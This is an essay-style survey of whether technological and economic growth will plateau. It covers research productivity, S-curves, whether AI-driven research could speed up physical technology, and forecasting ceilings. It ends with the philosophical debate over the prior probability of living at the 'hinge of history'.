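Chip density, unlike clock speed, went on growing at about 35% a year for decades, but at a rising cost. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set out to measure that cost, using

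research productivity = growth rate/effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is an industry's spending on research and development divided by a researcher's wage. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, describes it as the number of researchers the budget could hire if all of it went on hiring.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, while the number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its old level, or by about 7% a year. Yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew 6- to 24-fold. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, but productivity grows more slowly than it did then. Bloom and colleagues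 estimate that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

The decline in research productivity has exceptions. What's New Under the Sun notes that cotton and wheat yields kept growing for long periods with roughly constant research, and that research productivity in some medical fields rose before 1990. But other researchers have found the same decline among German and Chinese firms, much steeper in China, and a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu found it in machine learning. The number of computer vision researchers rose about tenfold without a visible increase in the pace of progress.

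Growth economists often write the relation as

(dA/dt)/A = αS^λ A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. If β is above 0, progress gets harder as technology advances. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Take β = 2 and a starting growth rate of 2% a year. The first doubling takes 75 years, the next 300 and the one after that 1,200. Growth slows enormously, yet technology never reaches a ceiling.

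The best-known criticism concerns what counts as an idea. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out that the result for Moore's law assumes that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, researchers would have become about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because a chip gained over a million times as many transistors a year by the end of that period. Bloom and colleagues did count fixed amounts in the medical case, where they measured years of life saved, so Guzey and colleagues don't think the cases can be compared. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly finds it hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first, since after 25 doublings a chip is 32 million times as dense.

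Bloom and colleagues replied that they studied exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit. They added that if growing numbers of researchers achieve only linear progress, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder. This answer is good enough for the question of plateaus, because people who expect the old growth rates to continue need to know how much research effort it takes to sustain them. But Guzey and colleagues are right that the title implies more than this. Needing 18 times as many people to double a chip's density doesn't mean that the world is running out of discoveries.

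Later research on firms reached a different conclusion about the cause. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of R&D had risen. Patents were still correlated with growth in a firm's productivity about as strongly as before, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, adds that firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough here is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The essay attributes the decline to markets in which productive firms no longer win customers from unproductive ones.

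*The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that firms' research in American manufacturing has become more effective, but that their rivals' research has too, which makes each innovation obsolete sooner. A firm can therefore invent more and gain less from it.

Patents are an awkward measure of ideas because American firms have patented more readily since the 1980s and because patents, like ideas, vary in size. The newer studies also don't overturn the 18-fold figure for chips. They change the outlook for growth more than they change the figures. If good inventions fail to spread because of how markets work, a change in competition policy could bring back faster growth, but no policy can replace easy discoveries that have already been made.

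### Whether many S-curves add up to one

Kurzweil expects a new S-curve to take over whenever an old one levels off, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so that the total keeps growing. Modis and LePoire expect the total to level off too.

If new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each adds its own S-curve to the total, either outcome is possible, depending on how the ceilings of successive curves compare.

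| Ceilings of successive curves | Running total | Shape of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 | Exponential |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Straight line |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | Levels off at 2 |

The total also grows more slowly if new curves start less often. So the disagreement is about technologies that don't exist yet, and the fact that every past technology levelled off isn't evidence for either side.

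LePoire's best example is fundamental physics. He sorts its discoveries since the late 16th century into topics, each of which follows an S-curve, and finds that the series as a whole does too. The topics developed fastest in the early and middle 20th century, with relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics. But where one topic ends and the next begins is a matter of judgment, as with Modis's milestones. LePoire also cites the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s, but that came from smaller families and had little to do with inventions.

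*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research since the 1950s, to yearly counts of well-known AI systems. In this model, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades around 2035–2040, unless somebody makes a fundamental breakthrough. The dispute is over whether such a breakthrough will come, and a fit to past data can't settle it, because a new wave can enter the model only after it has started to produce data. The data also count systems and papers, and a field can publish fewer papers while its machines get better.

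To make progress, both sides would first have to agree on a measure and stick to it. Otherwise a pessimist can cite clock speed and an optimist can cite calculations per dollar, and both will be right. The measure should also be far from any limit that all the technologies share. Lamps, for example, followed Kurzweil's pattern of handovers from one technology to the next for a century, then levelled off as Modis describes.

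If Kurzweil is right, the successors to today's technologies should already exist in some early form, with higher limits. Greer's post summarises two books by Smil that suggest there are now fewer such successors. Smil finds that most of the inventions behind modern life, such as electric motors, combustion engines, reinforced concrete and synthetic ammonia, date from 1867 to 1914. He counts only nuclear fission, rocketry and solid-state electronics as equally important later advances. He writes that an engineer of 1800 would have found the electric grid of 1900 incomprehensible, but that the builders of the 1900 grid would have recognised nearly every major part of the grid of 2000.

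Forgetting can't explain this pattern, since forgetting older inventions makes recent ones look more numerous. But old inventions have had longer to spread, which biases the count in their favour. A commenter on Greer's post objected that by the same reasoning a child stops developing between 10 and 15, because the organs stay in the same places.

Research effort provides a third kind of evidence, and the best so far. Bloom and colleagues considered the possibility that every existing product has stopped improving and all growth comes from new ones. In that case only figures for the whole economy matter, and they also show research productivity falling. Growth has continued, so new curves have kept arriving, but this has taken about 20 times as much research. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, replies that people also get better at finding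 ideas, and that over the long run this has usually outweighed the growing difficulty. That may be true, but it relies on the same uncertain early records as other claims of a long acceleration. Handovers between curves should become slower or smaller if the number of researchers stops growing, but that number could grow faster than ever if AI systems can do research.

### Whether abundant AI researchers would be enough

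Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, expects a vast population of superhuman AI systems to develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, splits claims like this into two parts. The first, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible, is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. The second is that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to radical physical technologies. Epoch AI says nobody knows whether this second part is true, because hardly anyone has worked out how hard the technologies are to build.

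It proposes to study one technology at a time. Researchers would define the technology exactly, state their assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AI workers, and then estimate how long those workers would take to develop it. Economic totals can't replace such estimates, because even if AI raised world output a hundredfold, we still wouldn't know whether people could travel to other stars.

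The method has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look worse. For AI it knows of only one public example, which favours Cotra's side. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks.

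*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also supports the case for research labour with a calculation. It uses the growth formula above, with λ at 3/4 and the other values based on Bloom and colleagues, and assumes that research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade once AI contributes as much as people do. Technology reaches about 50 times its starting level, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. The historical data behind the formula come from an economy with slow trials, regulators and reluctant customers, so the formula reflects practical obstacles to some extent. The calculation also shows how difficult progress is, since the 50-fold gain takes a nearly ten-million-fold increase in research effort.

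The argument's weak point is its extrapolation from the years 1930 to 2015, when research effort grew by 4.3% a year and laboratories, factories and test sites had time to grow along with it. Data from that period don't cover a case in which thinking becomes millions of times more abundant while a wheat field still gives one harvest a year. Amdahl's law applies to research as it does to processors. If half the time needed to develop a drug is spent waiting for patients' results, unlimited researchers can at most double the speed.

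People on Cotra's side can answer that the share of time spent waiting isn't fixed. Better researchers would choose more promising drugs, run more trials at once, simulate some of them, and, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, learn more from existing data. This seems right for many experiments, but the size of the effect will differ between technologies, which is why Epoch AI studies them separately.

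Even a good estimate of development time does not show whether anyone will want the result. Concorde flew commercially for 27 years, but when it retired in 2003 no airline replaced it with another supersonic aircraft. More engineers could have made it quieter and cheaper to run, and perhaps enough of them could have kept it in service. Whether AI can end a plateau therefore depends on what caused the plateau. Extra research labour helps most where design is the bottleneck, less where experiments take years, and least where customers are content with what they have.

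## What a future plateau would imply about the present

If growth continued forever at a constant rate, people at every date could say that the world had never changed so fast, and no date would stand out. Suppose instead that technology and output stop growing a few thousand years from now, and that civilisation then lasts another million years. A historian near the end of that time, with complete records, would find one stretch of rapid growth that included 2026, and would have no reason to single out her own century. Our impression of living during a rapid rise would therefore be correct, and not just an effect of when we happen to live.

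The inference assumes that growth will end, but not that it will end by a particular date. This helps because distant outcomes can be easier to predict than near ones. In Bostrom's example, we may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, yet be confident that she will have arrived after five hours.

A ceiling on the size of the economy also limits how many centuries can grow as fast as this one. At 2% growth a year, the economy would reach Karnofsky's ceiling of several world economies per atom in about 82 centuries. He therefore thinks ours will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. The limit holds whatever order the fast centuries come in, unless the economy shrinks and then repeats some of its earlier growth.

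But 82 centuries is longer than recorded history. It looks brief only compared with a much longer period, such as the 300,000 years our species has existed or a million-year plateau. If civilisation ended on reaching the ceiling, fast growth would have lasted for nearly half the time between the invention of farming and the end of civilisation.

### The time left before a ceiling

If a quantity now stands at y, grows at a steady rate r and can't exceed L, then

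time left = ln(L/y)/r

| Ceiling compared with today | What it stands for | Growth | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times higher | An illustration | 2% a year | About 350 years |
| 10^70 times higher | About two world economies per atom in the galaxy | 2% a year | About 8,100 years |
| 10^32 times higher | Forethought's estimate for AI that uses all the Sun's energy | Doubling every year | About 106 years |

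The ceiling of 10^32 is 10^29 times higher than the ceiling of 1,000, yet yearly doubling reaches it in less than a third of the time that slower growth takes to reach the lower one. As in the calculation about atoms, the growth rate matters much more than the ceiling, because the time needed increases only with the ceiling's logarithm.

The ceiling and the growth rate together determine which period stands out. With 106 years of growth left, that period is roughly this century, and a child born today might live to see most of the rise. With 350 years left, it is Parfit's "next few centuries". With 8,100 years left, people in the year 6000 could make the same claim about their own time, and the growth rate would not distinguish our century from the next eighty.

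Growth needn't stay steady. If output grows at 2% a year for 500 years and then starts to double every year, the first 500 years use up only about 4 of the 70 orders of magnitude, and the other 66 take about 220 years. A later historian would find those 220 years extraordinary and treat our own time as part of the lead-up. So a ceiling limits the total rise but doesn't imply that the fastest part is happening now.

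### Reading the ceiling from the curve

People could settle which case they are in if the growth curve revealed its own ceiling. On a logistic curve it hardly does until late. Percentage growth is k(1 − y/L), so at 10% of the ceiling it is only a tenth below the exponential rate k. The quantity reaches 10% of the ceiling ln(9)/k years before the midpoint and 90% the same number of years after it. The climb between them therefore takes

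2 ln(9)/k ≈ 4.4/k

years, or 220 years if k is 0.02.

| Share of the ceiling | Growth per year | Years until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 345 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 230 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 110 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 110 years past it |

In the 235 years it takes output to rise from 0.1% to 10% of the ceiling, growth slows by only 0.2 percentage points. Growth in world output varies far more than that from year to year, usually between slightly below zero and about 7%, according to Karnofsky. People at 10% of the ceiling would be 110 years from the midpoint and would see almost no sign of it in their figures.

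Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, tested how well a forecaster could do in such a position. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, sampled five points before the midpoint, added random error and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the forecaster already knew the growth rate. These averages are close to the true ceiling, but the method considered only ceilings between 0 and 2, and any single estimate was much less certain than the average.

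Real growth also may not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Before that point, even perfect data would not be enough to estimate the ceiling.

The errors also tend to run in one direction, with the plateau predicted too early and too low. Fitted S-curves tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling at about twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak for decades while production rose. A model published in July 2020 put the final number of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but a little over a year later the count was at least ten times as high. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, similarly warns that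 a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

This is a perspective artefact too, and it affects sceptics of endless growth, such as Modis with his milestones.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to results for models released up to November 2025 and got an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so theirs left room for only one more doubling from the June level. METR kept adding models to its plot until May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos. *On the estimation and validity of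 AI time horizons* (2026), which criticises METR's method, says the plot still depicts an exponential increase. Ge and colleagues had not offered their curve as a firm forecast, and wrote that data alone can't rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve.

Later data make the fit more reliable, but by then, as *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out, most of the development has already happened. Estimating a ceiling early requires knowing what limits growth. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are. For technology as a whole, the only known limits are physical, and they are too high to help predict when a plateau would come.

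### Plateaus, slow approaches and collapses

Growth could end in several ways, and they differ in what they imply about the present.

| Future | Is change unusually fast now? | Is the fast period brief? | Do people now have unusual influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One S-curve, then a long plateau | Yes | Yes, compared with the plateau | Only if their effects last into the plateau |
| Several rises with plateaus between them | Yes, but a later rise may be faster | This one is, but others follow | Only if later rises don't undo their effects |
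| A long, slow approach | Yes | Yes, though it has no clear end | Only if their effects last |
| Permanent collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they could prevent it |
| Repeated rise and collapse | Only compared with the slow periods | Each one is, but they keep coming | Probably little, unless they can break the cycle |

Bostrom sorts the possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By posthumanity he means a level of technology or wealth that radically changes the human condition, with or without changes to the body. Progress that levels off only at technological maturity would therefore count as posthumanity, and he uses "plateau" for a halt well before that.

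He thinks such an early halt is unlikely to be permanent. If progress stopped at today's level, humanity would have reached its final condition just when change was exceptionally fast. A somewhat later halt would need a cause, and he finds no good candidate. The laws of physics permit much more progress. Technical difficulty merely delays progress when inventors can break a problem into manageable steps, and to cause a halt it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. A decision to stop would have to bind every country for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might itself transform the human condition.

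*Beyond the Plateau*, an essay on a personal blog, defends the opposite view. It argues that power grids, chip factories and regulation are becoming bottlenecks, and that each generation of technology costs more and delivers less. Future generations might then find 21st-century technology "not fundamentally different from their own". The essay cites no evidence for the timing, and the existence of limits doesn't show that they are near. But if it is right, the great break in history came between about 1800 and now. Our descendants would regard the 19th and 20th centuries as unusual and see people of the 2020s as early members of their own era.

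If there are several rises, they may overlap so much that no plateau is visible between them. Ge and colleagues model AI progress as several S-curves multiplied together, each starting at a different time. The percentage growth of the product is the sum of the percentage growth of the curves, so it falls a little each time one curve levels off and recovers only if a new one starts. They attribute recent progress to models trained to reason step by step, and say that growth will end unless another breakthrough on that scale follows.

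The period of fast growth can be brief even if technology has no ceiling and progress only slows. In the earlier example, where each doubling of technology takes four times as long as the one before, fast growth ends within a lifetime. Growth starts at 2% a year, falls to 1% after 25 years and to 0.1% after 475. After 10,000 years, technology is 20 times its present level and still improving by about 0.005% a year.

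Collapse would also end the rise. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, calls the economic expansion of the last 0.08% of human history an anomaly and argues that collapse is inevitable, because neither greener growth nor deliberately shrinking the economy will keep humanity within the planet's limits. But he thinks a well-managed collapse could clear away obsolete structures and lead to new growth, in which case the present rise would be one of at least two. A reader commenting on Hanson's post *Dreamtime Drift* suggested instead that people who had to rebuild without cheap fossil fuels might never get as far again.

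If civilisations keep rising and falling, the brevity of each period of fast growth matters much less. Suppose each cycle lasts 5,000 years and includes 250 years of fast growth. Fast growth then fills 5% of history for as long as the cycles continue, and our rise is one of many. Bostrom doubts that this could go on for very long. The cause of the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle has even a 1% chance of ending in extinction or lasting escape from the pattern, the chance that the pattern survives 500 cycles is about 0.7%. He thinks a plateau is somewhat more likely to last, because a very stable political system might preserve it.

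### Hanson's dream time

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson imagines how people in the distant future will see our period. He expects them to live more like our hunting ancestors than like us, in scattered societies that grow slowly and have little contact with each other. He also expects almost everything worth knowing to be common knowledge by then, so important discoveries will be rare.

Hanson also expects most of them to be poor, because incomes have risen only while output has grown faster than population. Richer nations now have fewer children, but some groups, such as the Hutterites, still have many. A group of 50,000 people that doubled every 25 years would number about 52 billion after 500 years. Hanson argues that unless someone prevents it, such groups will eventually outgrow any economy and bring income per person down to near subsistence, though he thinks people will be basically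 happy.

Hanson calls the brief period between the two slow ages the "dreamtime", a word he borrows from accounts of Aboriginal belief. He thinks people now are richer than people before or after, so they can hold false beliefs and act on them without dying. The world changes too fast for them to notice which beliefs fail, and professional storytellers and advertisers have become very good at persuasion. Hanson fears that a few choices about nuclear weapons or "rampaging robots", for example, could permanently change the options open to our descendants, and that people may make those choices based on delusions.

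One reader replied that freedom to reproduce won't be universal, because whoever is in charge will restrict it where it causes trouble. Large families may not persist either, since children can leave the group they were born into. But these objections affect only the forecast of poverty. The dream time would be just as brief if our descendants were few and rich, provided that growth and discovery still ended.

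The present's influence is harder to establish. Hanson's reason for thinking it influential is that worldwide coordination and worldwide destruction are both possible now and will be much harder once people have spread through space. However, he also expects competition among these scattered societies to bring behaviour back to whatever helps people survive and reproduce. If it does, most of the values and customs that people choose today will disappear, however important the choice seemed. The choices that last would be those that affect who survives or what later people can do.

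In *Dreamtime Drift*, written nearly 15 years later, Hanson says his interest in delusions had distracted him. He had noticed that cultures were becoming less varied and faced less competitive pressure, but he had missed how quickly they were changing from within and had thought little about how painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be. His focus therefore shifts from how our era differs from others to how events unfold within it.

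### Whether every view of the future is wild

Many people distrust any argument that they live at a special time. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky replies that they can't avoid that conclusion by being cautious. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will cause an explosion in productivity by 2100, quickly followed by technological maturity and the settlement of the galaxy. He admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur about Earth, so he considers more cautious views.

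A conservative might say that we won't begin settling the galaxy for 500 years, or even 100,000, and that many civilisations will rise and fall before then. Such a delay hardly matters on the scale of the galaxy's history. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide that covers 15 billion years, 100,000 years take up less than a hundredth of a pixel. Even on the conservative view, then, we live just before the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to widely inhabited.

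Humanity may never spread through the galaxy. Lasting settlements in space could be impossible, nobody may want them, humanity could die out first, or aliens could stop us. Karnofsky gives all such possibilities together a probability of more than 50%, but he thinks it would take "wild" confidence to call them overwhelmingly likely. To explain why we see no sign of anyone else in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars, he favours the view that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that humanity has already taken the most unlikely steps towards spreading through the galaxy.

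In this argument, the conservative view is "wild" because it makes humanity's position extraordinary, but the sceptical view is "wild" because the sceptic is extraordinarily certain. Someone who gives galactic settlement a 30% chance isn't overconfident, yet still thinks it will probably never happen. So the argument shows that we shouldn't dismiss the idea that humanity's position is special, but not that every reasonable view implies it.

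It also does little to set our century apart. At 130 million births a year, 13 trillion people would be born in the next 100,000 years, and all of them could say they lived just before the settlement of the galaxy. Karnofsky himself separates two claims in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*. The first, that we are among the galaxy's earliest intelligent life, holds even if expansion takes 100,000 years to begin. The second, that expansion might begin much sooner, depends on growth accelerating again.

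Settling the galaxy would not prolong fast growth by much, either. If the frontier moves outward at a constant speed, the volume inside it grows as t³, so its growth rate is 3/t whatever the speed. Territory then grows by less than 2% a year after 150 years and by only 0.03% after 10,000, so fast growth lasts only for centuries. Karnofsky estimates that ships as fast as today's fastest would need about 1.4 billion years to reach the edge of the galaxy. For nearly all of that time, growth from new territory would be slower than population growth in the Stone Age villages of 8000 BC.

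### Why a brief rise need not be an influential one

Some readers of Karnofsky's argument about atoms answered that if growth can continue for thousands of years, its end needn't concern them now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he tries to picture history as an observer billions of years old would, to whom a few thousand years would seem very short. He adds that far more people will live in the long future than in the next few generations, so anything we can do for them matters a great deal. He isn't convinced that we can't affect their lives, and gives reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe as an obvious example of how we could, but he doesn't infer this ability from the brevity of growth.

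Influence over a long plateau depends on how quickly the effects of a choice fade. Suppose that a reform made today improves the world by one unit a year, and that half of the remaining effect disappears every century. Its total effect, however long the plateau lasts, is at most

100/ln(2) ≈ 144 units

If the effect never fades, a million-year plateau gives a total of a million units, about 7,000 times as much. The growth curve is the same in both cases.

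This gap is wider if Bostrom is right that humanity will reach technological maturity whatever order the inventions come in. Inventing something during the rise would then mostly make it arrive earlier, without changing what the plateau contains. But Bostrom allows that the order of inventions, the laws and customs around them, and chance may affect how people use their capabilities. These differences could give the present lasting influence only if some of them survived, through lock-in or because one path ends in extinction and another doesn't.

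A plateau might help institutions survive, since new technologies can disrupt old ones, but a million years also gives people plenty of time to change their minds. If a plateau does preserve institutions, it will preserve the ones in place when it begins, so the people alive then may have more influence than anyone who lived during the growth before it. Those people are unlikely to be us if growth continues for another 8,100 years, but they could be our grandchildren if it continues for only 106.

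## How likely an observer is to live at a special time

If a long plateau follows the present rise, nearly everyone who ever lives will live during the plateau. Most people would never experience fast growth or make choices that shape everything afterwards. Some philosophers conclude that anyone who believes she does either is probably mistaken. Their argument relies on a rule for reasoning about one's own place in history and a guess at how many people there will be, without any data about growth or technology.

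### Reasoning as if picked at random

The rule is Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption. It tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the class of observers to which you belong, known as your reference class. Mogensen gives the example of a party with 20 guests. You are one of them, and you learn that the host secretly admires 4 of the 20. If you know nothing else, you should be 20% confident that you are one of the four. The chance that you are the guest the host admires most is 1 in 20, or 5%. In general, if m of n observers have some property,

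prior probability that you have it = m/n

A prior probability is the probability you give a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. If you then remember that the host has just proposed to you, you will stop using the 5% figure.

### One in a million trillion

MacAskill applies the rule to the hinge of history hypothesis, which he states as the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will live. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. A billion people per century would make 10^16 people. If humanity also settles 0.1% of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, with as many people at each, the total is 10^24, or a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then

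10^6/10^24 = 10^-18

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million, which is about the chance of winning a lottery.

Evidence can raise a low prior, according to the formula

final odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in 10 takes a Bayes factor of over 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for the hinge of history rests on informal arguments about the future, and he can't see how they could be millions of times stronger than the evidence from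 a good trial.

He had made the argument earlier in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. There he asked how likely our century is to be the most influential. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which means that at least a million centuries lie ahead on average, so he put the chance at one in a million. He raised this to 1 in 100,000 by counting only the first tenth of that time.

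William Kiely, a commenter, showed that this couldn't be right. A trillion years contain 10 billion centuries. If each had a one in a million chance of being the most influential, the chances would add up to 10,000, not 1. MacAskill agreed and added a correction in March 2020. If civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior is 1/n, and the claim to assess is that we live in the most influential century and also have an enormous future ahead of us. The published chapter keeps this combined claim but counts people instead of centuries.

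### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the claim is no longer Parfit's. MacAskill's version can be true only if humanity survives for a very long time, so someone who knew it was true would see no urgency in reducing the risk of extinction this century, whereas Parfit considers the next few centuries decisive because of that risk.

The prior is no longer tiny if the hypothesis says that the future population is astronomical on average, rather than certain to be astronomical. This change seems like an easy repair because it lets people who think extinction is quite likely accept the hypothesis. Even a small chance of a trillion trillion people makes the average enormous.

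To see why, suppose that the host of the party tosses a coin and has 10 guests if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. The average number of guests is 505, and 1/505 is about 0.2%. But if you would have been a guest either way, your chance of being the one the host admires most is

1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000 = 5.05%

which is 25 times higher. The small party contributes nearly all of it. In the same way, if N is the number of present and future people in millions, the prior of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N, written E(1/N), and not 1/E(N), which is one divided by the average.

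Mogensen supposes that there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. N is then 7,700 with a probability of 0.1, so

E(1/N) ≥ 0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1.3 × 10^-5

or about 1 in 77,000. This is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, however many people live in the futures where humanity survives.

The whole increase comes from futures in which nobody lives after us. MacAskill had already raised this point with Kiely, arguing that being the most influential person in a small population matters much less than in a vast one, so people who care mainly about the distant future can ignore the small populations. Kiely answered that a population may be small only because its members failed to prevent a catastrophe, and that their choices mattered enormously because they could have given humanity a vast future. Kiely seems right, because if people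 can affect how long humanity lasts, we can't assume a long future before asking how much influence they have.

Mogensen's formula holds only if we ignore one possible kind of evidence. If the host chooses the guests at random from a list of 1,000 friends, your invitation is evidence that the party is the larger one, because you would be 100 times more likely to be invited to it than to the smaller one. Taking this into account reduces your chance of being the most admired guest from 5.05% to 1/505, or about 0.2%.

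Applied to history, this is the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that many people exist. MacAskill accepts it, and it makes 1/E(N) the right prior after all, but only until you learn when you live. The present generation has 7.7 billion members whether or not anyone follows it, so learning that you belong to it cancels the effect, and the answer returns to at least 1 in 77,000. Without the self-indication assumption, learning that you live this early makes a short future far more likely than you previously thought, a conclusion known as the doomsday argument.

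### People, years or centuries

The answer also depends on whether we count centuries or people. Suppose humanity lasts 10,000 more centuries, with 10 billion people in this century and 1 billion in each later one, for a total of about 10 trillion.

| Claim | What is equally likely | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| This is the most influential year | Each of 1 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| The most influential person lives in this century | Each of 10,000 centuries | 1 in 10,000 |
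| The most influential person lives in this century | Each of 10 trillion people | 1 in 1,000 |
| You are among the million most influential people | Each of 10 trillion people | 1 in 10 million |
| This is the most influential 20-year period of the next 1,000 years | Each of 50 periods | 1 in 50 |

Most of these differences are harmless because the claims are different. For example, a century is more likely than a single year to contain the most influential moment. But two of the rows have different answers to the same question. The present century is ten times as likely to contain the most influential person if we count people rather than centuries, because it has ten times as many people as the others.

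In *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, Ben Snodin points out that someone deciding whether to spend money now or save it only needs to compare the present with future times she could pass the money on to, which may not extend much beyond a thousand years. If the best time to spend is a single 20-year period in that span, the prior probability that we are in it is 1 in 50. Snodin thinks this is a reason to be sceptical, but not an overwhelming one.

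A harder problem is that the rule does not tell us who belongs to the reference class. It could include earlier human species, intelligent aliens or conscious software. If the inhabitants of the far future are too different from us to belong to our reference class, they don't lower the prior, however many there are. As one commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out, the future could therefore be very long overall but short for our reference class.

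### Whether influence should fall mostly on early people

The philosopher Toby Ord thought that MacAskill's argument depended mostly on his prior, and that the prior was the wrong one. If humanity dies out or its values become permanently fixed, no later century can be decisive in the same way. The chance that a given century is the decisive one should therefore fall as we look further ahead.

As an illustration, Ord used Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n periods, and you know nothing else about it, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next period as

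1/(n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000. But Ord thinks we should measure time in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which makes the chance about 1 in 20. He slightly prefers another version of the rule that halves these figures. Even then, the prior is thousands of times higher than the one in MacAskill's post.

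MacAskill replied that the same rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have had to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she expected billions of successors. And if there are only ever three people, their chances add up to

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

although one of them must be the strongest. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later.

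The two priors partly address different claims. Ord's rule gives the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill is estimating the chance that people now can do more good than anyone else. If an unpreventable disaster killed everyone, for example, its victims would have lived at a decisive time but had no influence. Another commenter drew a similar distinction between when something first happens and when it happens most. We should expect the first year in which someone is called Steve to come early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come much later.

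Ord's rule also fits the past badly, as he admitted. It gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event. MacAskill suggested that going so long without one should make us think such events are rare.

But the original forum version of MacAskill's own prior had the opposite problem, because it implied an extremely low risk of extinction. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris calculated that for civilisation to have a 0.01% chance of lasting 10 billion centuries at a constant risk, the risk per century can be only about 0.00000009%. Shlegeris accepts that MacAskill's correction removes this implication.

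Greg Lewis, who does a lot of forecasting, saw a more general problem. Before anyone had modelled the climate effects of nuclear war, people could have used the same reasoning to dismiss the danger of nuclear winter almost completely, just by estimating how many people might live in the far future. That estimate contains no information about soot in the atmosphere, so it shouldn't settle the question.

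### Lottery tickets and shuffled decks

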